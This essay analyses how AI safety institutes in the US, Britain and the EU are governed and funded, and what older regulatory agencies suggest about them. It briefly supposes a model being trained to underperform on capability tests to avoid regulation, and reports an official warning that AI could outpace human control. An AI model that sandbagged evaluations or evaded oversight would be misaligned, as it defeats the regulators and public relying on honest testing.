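In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. OpenAI, whose systems the centre tests, had already urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The company may value the tests, or it may prefer voluntary testing to regulation.

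On 29 September Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The White House announced a voluntary safety accord with AI companies on the same day. The vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". By November his administration had not explained how it would monitor them.

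### The case for moving closer to the White House

In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics feared that officials might soften or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry.

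The opposite argument is that a small unit inside a measurement agency has little influence, and that moving it closer to the president could bring it attention and money. CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Power over AI policy has also moved. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). If a testing centre never reaches these people, its reports might go unused even if they are excellent.

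The argument is reasonable, and the British institute has gained a good deal from its access to prime ministers. But by November CAISSI had received no extra money from the arrangement and was still not publishing. It had stopped publishing by August, before the reported change, so the White House may not be to blame. Still, the lack of publications makes the new arrangement harder to judge, because outsiders cannot compare the centre's findings with what the administration says about them.

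### A bill with the wrong numbers

The House Science Committee voted unanimously on 25 June to advance a bill that would establish the centre in statute. The bill, by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, limit the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

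Obernolte himself called the money insufficient. He proposed $100 million a year and an end to the cap on experts, then withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right figures. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more money and promised to settle the amount later. An authorisation only sets a ceiling, and Congress must still appropriate the money each year. For 2026 it provided up to $10 million.

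The bill would address the centre's most obvious weakness, its lack of a statutory basis. David Lewis found that agencies created by statute last longer, and a statute gave the consumer bureau's staff grounds to fight its closure in court. But a statute would not by itself get a director appointed or reports published.

The bill does not appear to have become law, since in November the centre still had its old budget and a different name from the one in the bill. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Obernolte is also working with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan on a broader draft that would establish the centre in law and override many state AI laws. The centre's legal basis could then depend on a deal over laws like California's.

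### From safety to security in London

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a new team to work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child abuse.

The renaming changed the institute's work less than it might seem. Its first published test results had already left out bias, and it kept studying some of AI's effects on society. In December 2025, its researchers published an experiment on political persuasion by chatbots, with nearly 77,000 British participants. But the renaming made leaving out bias official policy, so people worried about discrimination had to look elsewhere.

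Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has since asked for a separate regulator "with teeth" to cover the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy. The government's reply was due on 14 November 2026 but had not appeared three days later.

AISI is still a research body inside government, and no law gives its leaders fixed terms or the institute its own budget. Before the 2024 election, Labour promised to regulate the companies building the most powerful models. That November, Kyle said a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. Two years later, Britain has no such law.

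### Seventeen days without new models

In late September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. It argued that the two developers should go to US reviewers first "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). It also wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before anyone shared them with partners (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*).

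This was a request rather than an order, but the companies did not object. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Anthropic then limited the institute's access to its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The White House is therefore probably not responsible for every gap in the institute's access.

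The administration soon reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that developers could again share models with AISI before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, say the interruption lasted 17 days. They consider the institute highly effective and credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but conclude that it can no longer count on its privileged access.

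The security argument had some merit, since an unreleased model is a valuable target for spies and each extra tester is another place it could leak from. But American and British officials had tested models together since 2024, and the White House dropped the request within three weeks with no public sign that British security had improved. The demand for an American review first was also less persuasive because CAISI, an obvious candidate to carry it out, was so short of money and leadership.

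Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only legislation could give AISI the power to compel access. A British law would have strengthened the institute's position. If it had made early testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, a company would have had to weigh a White House request against the loss of that market. But the law could not have forced an American company to hand over a model that it had decided not to sell there.

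### What MPs want from the institute

The institute must at least answer questions in Parliament, unlike the poor law commissioners of the 1830s. On 13 October it gave evidence alongside senior officials, after panels of former AI company employees and of current staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. The hearing opened a long-term inquiry (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

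The committee's first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), followed on 18 November. It praises the institute's work as "invaluable" and lists ten gaps in British policy. It argues that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to models before release, the disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. That last problem would remain even if every company gave AISI access to every model, because AISI can tell a company that its safeguards are weak, but nobody in Britain has a specific power to stop the release.

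The MPs want Parliament to close these gaps with legislation. They also want ministers, who answer to Parliament, to decide which risks the country should accept. AISI would supply the expertise and elected politicians would decide what to do with it, whereas James Landis wanted one agency to do both.

People who move between government and AI companies pose another problem for public trust. In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, questioned how Matt Clifford could take a global lobbying job at Anthropic and remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. She called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Clifford had advised the prime minister on AI and helped prepare the Bletchley summit. Although ARIA is separate from AISI, the government and the companies have drawn advisers from the same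 small group of people.

### The letter of 29 November

*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by directors Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, is the institute's most prominent intervention so far. They warned that AI companies' use of AI to build their next models had brought self-improvement without human involvement much closer. Though "highly uncertain", they believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They saw "no reliable evidence" that existing safety techniques "will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

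The warning about losing control rests partly on measurements. The institute had found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it was doubling in less than five. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, adds that the strongest models since then have improved faster still. These figures show rapid progress in one skill, but the warning goes well beyond them and rests more on the directors' judgement.

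Burnham had the letter published on 30 November and used it before a committee of MPs the same day. His response, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), is to chair a new cabinet committee on AI and seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", while Britain leads the G20 in 2027. The Budget had provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, so only part of the money is for the institute's kind of work.

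He also announced that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The institute, which had no rules to write when it was founded, is now drafting standards that governments may adopt. This moves it closer to the older pattern of expert agencies.

The letter is good evidence of the institute's influence but weaker evidence of its independence. The institute's directors gave the prime minister a blunt warning and he made it public, which CAISSI's staff could not count on in Washington. But the warning supported a policy Burnham wanted to promote. A harder test of independence would be a finding that embarrassed the government, for example about an AI system a ministry had just bought.

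Burnham did not announce a law giving the institute access to models. His Cyber Security and Resilience Bill covers essential services, data centres and IT providers, and would make them report serious attacks within 24 hours. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), had told MPs in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, describes a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address, and this still seemed to be true in early December.

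### The AI Office's legal powers

The European Commission's AI Office can legally compel companies to cooperate. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from companies that make general-purpose models. If these are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can order a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine companies, including for refusing access, up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

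The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026, so there is little record of how it will use them. They apply to companies that put models on the European market, so they are better suited to models on sale than to models a company is still testing or using only internally. The British institute's early access has been most valuable for those unreleased models.

The AI Office has a stronger mandate than AISI, but it is not an independent agency. It is part of the European Commission, which appoints its leaders, and the EU treaties do not protect its independence as they protect the European Central Bank's. It also helps promote European AI, which gives it a milder form of the conflict the Atomic Energy Commission faced in both promoting and regulating nuclear power. Because the European Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, a large fine on an American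 AI company could become a diplomatic matter before the technical questions are settled.

### Evaluators inside the companies

While the public institutes were arguing about access, two companies let private evaluators into their offices. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six people from the non-profit METR would have access similar to its own employees' (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). METR began as the testing project at Christiano's Alignment Research Center, so the founding network supplied these testers too. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

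OpenAI followed in mid-November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names four organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which each work within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. A delay may matter more than a redaction, because a warning about a model helps much less once millions of people are using it.

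Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fits their access, since people who spend months in a company can learn things that a short test of a finished model would miss. But METR's staff have less power than bank examiners, who work for the state. A bank cannot choose its examiners or limit what they may see. METR is better placed to publish its findings, because bank examiners' reports are normally secret.

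The accountants who certified company books under the 1933 Securities Act are a closer comparison, but companies had to use them and investors could sue them. OpenAI and Anthropic gave their evaluators access voluntarily and can presumably withdraw it.

The White House may take self-regulation further. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton, who chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, would know this model from the stock exchanges. But CAISSI has no power over AI companies comparable to the SEC's legal power over the exchanges.

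In the United States, the most detailed testing seems to be moving from public to private bodies. Britain is partly encouraging a similar market. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help private testing firms win customers, and note that the government thinks the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. But Britain is also putting more public money into testing. Several national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. In Europe, the Commission would keep the legal power even if it hired outside experts to run the tests.

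Private evaluators cannot easily replace governments in testing for weapons risks, because the most relevant knowledge of biological and chemical weapons is often secret. But these evaluators may be more open with the public than a government laboratory. METR can publish what it finds at Anthropic, with redactions, while CAISI had stopped releasing its reports by August.

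## What should AI safety institutes learn?

METR can publish what it finds at Anthropic because the company agreed to it, and the company could withdraw that agreement. The public institutes are not much more secure. Most can test only what developers choose to share, and the British and American governments can close their institutes without a legislative vote. The history of older agencies suggests six ways to strengthen the institutes. The comparison is inexact because most of those agencies made or enforced rules, while the institutes mainly test and advise.

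### A legal basis and guaranteed access

Congress created the consumer bureau by law, so its staff could fight its closure in court. Governments should establish their AI institutes by law too, and should require developers to let the institutes test the most capable models before release. Companies now grant this access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, which Elham Tabassi, the American institute's first chief technology officer, wrote with Nguyen and Duffy.

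Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* would require a licence, based on an independent audit, for every frontier model. To prevent long delays, an audit would count as approved after a set time. The SEC's twenty-day limit worked similarly but had slipped badly by 1960, so a deadline's effectiveness depends on the staff who have to meet it.

Giving an agency legal protection may invite attacks on it. Before the consumer bureau opened, Republican senators vowed to block any director. A debt-relief firm later challenged the director's protection from removal in the Supreme Court, and payday lenders challenged the bureau's funding there. A voluntary institute gives opponents less to sue over, and companies may share more with it than they would with a regulator. *Governing AI Without Agencies* adds that recent Supreme Court decisions have made it easier for companies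 to challenge agencies' rules, and expects the industry to do much of its own regulating in the near term. These are good reasons to give an institute few powers, but weaker reasons to leave it without a statute, since CAISSI had no legal protection and was still renamed twice and lost two directors within months.

The comparison with the consumer bureau may not hold for access to models, particularly in Britain. The bureau could demand documents from lenders that operated in the United States, whereas AISI wants to see American models before anyone sells them in Britain. A long contract might help. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that companies sign a single agreement to give an evaluator money and access for several years, including access to systems they use only internally, so that they cannot quietly withdraw either. A government institute should refuse the money, but it could ask for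 access on the same terms.

### Testing apart from promotion

The Atomic Energy Commission lost public trust partly because it judged the safety of reactors it had spent twenty years promoting. An AI institute should have no duty to help the industry grow, and its head should not report to an official who has that duty. Neither the American nor the British institute meets this standard. The American institute, CAISI, now has "Innovation" in its name, and Britain's AISI belongs to the department that promotes British AI.

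Placing an AI safety institute in a department that promotes the AI industry has advantages for the institute. Ministers who want their country to lead in AI have a reason to fund people who understand it, and developers may cooperate more readily with an office that also helps them. An institute in a department with no interest in the industry might be independent but have little influence. Separating regulation from promotion can also disappoint, as it did in US nuclear power, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's staff and habits.

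Because AI safety institutes do not build models, their conflict of interest is milder than that of the nuclear commission, which had its own reactor programme to protect. A less drastic remedy might therefore be enough. A government could keep the institute in its current department, give it a separate budget, and bar anyone responsible for attracting AI investment from seeing or editing test reports before they are final.

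### Recruitment beyond the founding network

Physicists taught the US Atomic Energy Commission to look for radiation, and it ignored the hot water that reactors discharged into rivers. AI safety researchers could similarly lead the institutes to overlook other harms, so the institutes should also recruit people who have studied discrimination, consumer fraud, product safety or workplace accidents.

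Reserving posts for people from other fields could make the institutes less skilled and slower. Very few people can test an advanced model well, and most of them already know one another. An analysis on artificialintelligenceact.eu credits AISI's success in hiring from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to pay that was unusually high for government, a much faster hiring process and a team of headhunters who travelled to California. Some reserved posts might stay empty while models improved. The American institute has reportedly already lost one qualified director, Collin Burns, because of screening by background.

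People from outside an advocacy network also have blind spots. For example, the pesticide officials who joined the EPA from the Department of Agriculture had not campaigned for the agency, and they defended DDT. AI safety may also be less closed than nuclear physics was, since about half the authors in Roytburg and Miller's network had worked on both safety and ethics.

An institute can reduce this drawback by distinguishing between building a test and choosing what to test. Measuring whether a model can help make a pathogen takes rare technical skill, but deciding whether to spend the next £1 million on pathogens or on fraud against pensioners does not. Institutes should keep hiring the best test-builders, wherever they come from, and recruit more widely for the people who set priorities. In the longer run, they could also enlarge the supply of skilled people. Nguyen and colleagues propose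 scholarships in return for public service, stable careers, and conflict-of-interest rules that would stop evaluation from being "a waystation to frontier company employment".

### Outside members with real votes

The British embryo authority has a lay majority, which protected it from the charge that scientists were judging themselves. An AI institute could also have a board with a lay majority, which would vote on testing priorities and disputes over publication. A board of nine might have four members with experience of advanced AI and five without, including at least one known critic of the institute's approach.

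A general instruction to keep the board balanced would probably fail. American law already requires federal advisory committees to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", but Feinstein and Hemel (2020) found in *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies* that the committees leaned left under Democratic presidents and right under Republican ones. The study used campaign donations to estimate the politics of a random sample of more than 1,000 committee members across 21 years and four administrations.

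Donations are a rough measure because they show which party someone supports, not their views on arsenic in drinking water. Some of the tilt may also exist because experts prefer to serve a president they like. But Feinstein and Hemel also found that agencies created and convened committees more often when their career staff disagreed with the administration. In one of their case studies, President George W. Bush's appointees used a committee on childhood lead poisoning to override the objections of career officials. A minister who chose an AI institute's outside members could use them to override its scientists.

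Feinstein and Hemel suggest more specific membership rules, such as a balance between political parties. Party balance would suit AI badly, because opinions about its dangers do not follow party lines closely. A better rule would fix the share of professionals, as the embryo authority's law does, and let bodies outside government nominate some members. Universities, consumer groups and trade unions could each fill a seat.

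Lay members may slow an institute down, and they may need security clearance because much of its information is secret. Officials could then remove a troublesome member by withdrawing the clearance, as the Atomic Energy Commission did to Oppenheimer. Members of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority make decisions that matter, because they vote on licences, and the limit they enforce is one that anyone can understand. An AI board would lack both advantages, and a lay member who has to choose between two tests of a model's ability to deceive its users may simply follow the staff's advice.

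### Technical limits with review dates

OSHA still enforces most of its exposure limits from 1971 because it needs far more evidence to change a limit than it needed to adopt the first ones. Legislators should state the purpose of an AI rule in the statute and leave any numerical limit to a regulation or guideline, with a date by which officials must confirm or replace it.

Rules that are easy to revise are also easy to weaken. California's privacy agency heavily cut its draft rules on automated decisions after businesses and the governor objected, and no amendment clause prevented it. For an institute without powers, abolition is a more urgent risk than rigidity. CAISI has a small budget and no permanent director, and it could close before any of its tests is out of date.

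An agency's opponents can even use a review date against it. In 1854, Parliament removed Chadwick from public health by refusing to renew his board's powers. The review date should therefore apply to the number, not to the institute.

AI limits become outdated faster than the analogy with workplace chemicals suggests. Hexane is as poisonous as it was in 1971, so its exposure limit becomes outdated only as we learn more about it. The computing thresholds in European and Californian law also become outdated because the same amount of computing produces more capable models as training methods improve.

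### Worked example: a computing threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

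The numbers count the additions and multiplications that a computer performs in training. A language model learns by predicting text, which it receives in fragments called *tokens*. It has *N* parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from *D* tokens. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to correct the parameters afterwards, so the total is roughly *C* = 6*ND*. For three invented models:

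| Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Over the EU's number? | Over California's? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 10 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, and a regulator can check the figure without having to agree with the developer about how dangerous the model is. Mary Warnock wanted the limit on embryo research set in days for much the same reason. But an embryo develops as much in fourteen days now as it did in 1984, whereas training with 10²⁵ operations produces a more capable model each year.

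Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, training that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about 27 months. By about the end of 2027, developers could therefore match a model that just reached California's threshold of 10²⁶ when the governor signed SB 53, in September 2025, while staying below even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

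Epoch's range for the halving time was five to fourteen months, so the crossing could come anywhere between early 2027 and mid-2029. The estimate is also based on how well models predict text, and dangerous skills may spread faster or slower. Both laws count only training compute, so they leave out gains from letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers.

A fixed compute threshold becomes too broad as well as too narrow. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford to train models with 10²⁵ operations, and Epoch had identified more than 30 models above that level by mid-2025. Some of these are now far behind the best models, but the presumption of systemic risk still applies to them.

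Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed in July 2026 to replace the count with tests. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind. Under his plan a model would qualify as "Frontier-class" if it scored above set levels on a group of benchmarks, which a standards body would update regularly. This is one of at least five ways to keep a threshold current:

| Method | Where it exists | Advantage | Weakness |
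|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators change the number | California, where a state department must recommend changes every year from 2027 | Elected members decide | It may take years |
| A regulator changes the number | The EU, where Parliament or the member states can block the Commission's change | It may take only months | Companies will lobby the regulator |
| The number falls by a fixed formula | Nowhere yet | Nobody has to act | The formula will be wrong if the pace of progress changes |
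| Tests of capability replace the number | Hassabis's proposal | They measure what matters | Nobody knows the result until after training |
| A regulator names individual models | The EU, for models below the number | It catches exceptions | The regulator must first hear about the model |

Tests are a less settled way to decide which companies the rules cover than a count of operations, though they seem the natural choice. Nguyen and colleagues point out that models soon reach the top scores on benchmarks, results often come without any measure of their uncertainty, and a system may change after its test. A developer could also train a model to do badly to avoid the rules. Whoever chooses the benchmarks also decides which companies are covered.

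Combining a compute threshold with tests would work better than using either alone. The law could require companies to notify the regulator when a model's training passes a set number of operations, and the regulator could then use tests to decide which duties apply. The regulator would also need the power to designate smaller models that perform unexpectedly well. The EU already has most of this system, while California's legislature has to pass a new law to change its threshold.

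Companies would support raising the threshold because it would free them from duties, just as biologists supported looser rules on recombinant DNA. Lowering it would bring in new companies, which would resist as employers resisted OSHA. A review date alone would not overcome that resistance, because officials could miss the date. The law could instead lower the threshold by a fixed formula unless officials act, so that companies that want a higher threshold would have to argue for it.

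### A right to publish and a minister who answers

In 1956 the US Atomic Energy Commission concealed its advisers' doubts about the Fermi reactor, and Congress then required it to publish their reports. The head of an AI safety institute should have a legal right to publish findings after a fixed period, say 30 days, with cuts only for security or trade secrets. One named minister should also answer for the institute in the legislature, since Britain's poor law commissioners had no minister to do this for them.

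In *How Not to Design Expert Bureaucracy*, Wagner (2025) argues that political officials of either party can control scientists' work at every stage in American health and environmental agencies. They can keep their interventions secret as part of internal deliberation, and they choose the outside scientists who review the work. Wagner proposes that courts defer more to agencies that document how they reached their findings. This would do little for CAISI, which makes no rules to defend in court, so it needs a direct right to publish.

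Publishing a report on how a model's safeguards fail could help someone defeat them, and companies might share less with an institute that publishes embarrassing findings. Nguyen and colleagues recommend three tiers: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. They want the tiers fixed from the start, because officials tend to classify more when nobody has defined the limits.

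The two parts of this recommendation also conflict, because a minister who has to defend the institute will want to approve what it says. The law should give the minister advance notice of a report and a duty to reply, but no veto. The Victorian lesson may not apply in the United States at all, because cabinet members there do not sit in Congress and the president can dismiss them. An American institute might gain more from a duty to report directly to congressional committees.

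### An industry body on the model of FINRA

Hassabis's proposal would put much of this work outside government, in an AI standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organization that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. Brokers fund it and the SEC supervises it. The AI body would get most of its money from industry and operate under federal oversight, and its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. At first, companies would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

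Demis Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the watchdog running "before year-end" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the idea and that OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "thoughtful". David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser and usually an opponent of technology regulation, preferred it to direct government control.

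The best argument for the plan is that industry has the money to carry it out. Large-scale testing needs expensive computing and people whom AI companies pay very well, and CAISSI's budget will not buy much of either. Industry could provide both quickly, and a body that sets its own benchmarks could revise them every few months. Supervision could limit the conflict of interest. The Cato Institute describes a version in which accredited evaluators test models but a federal agency makes the final decision whenever a release could be blocked.

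FINRA's record is less encouraging. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply. SLCG, a consulting firm, found that in the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokers "restricted", it labelled none, although SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises lawyers who sue over securities, so it has an interest in finding fault, but that interest doesn't easily explain a count of zero. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry-funded testing to the credit-rating agencies, which charged the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Nguyen and colleagues would let AI companies pay for shared testing tools but not for the standards that define "safe".

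Rivals fear that an industry standards body will exclude them. The Straits Times (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* that the head of the Canadian company Cohere accuses the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He competes with them, but his concern is reasonable because an expensive test burdens a small company more than a large one. Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical reasons for starting with a voluntary system but wanted a precise timetable for making it compulsory. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader ...* (Steele, 2026) accepts self-regulation as part of AI governance, provided that public regulation accompanies it.

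By September the plan no longer included government oversight. A draft White House order had failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The three companies decided to go ahead anyway and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. It would set standards for outside testing, write rules for reporting incidents, and accredit auditors, according to 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The working group had not settled whether the body would test models itself or how it would divide the work with CAISSI. Its possible scientific advisers included METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, though the organisers had not yet approached everyone on their list. The network that supplied the public institutes' first technical leaders may therefore supply the private body's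 too.

Without government oversight, the new authority would share little with FINRA except its source of funding. Brokers must obey FINRA to stay in business, and the SEC can overrule it. The companies already have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Lawfare criticises for lacking statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. Rival companies that agreed to delay their products without a public body's approval might also break competition law.
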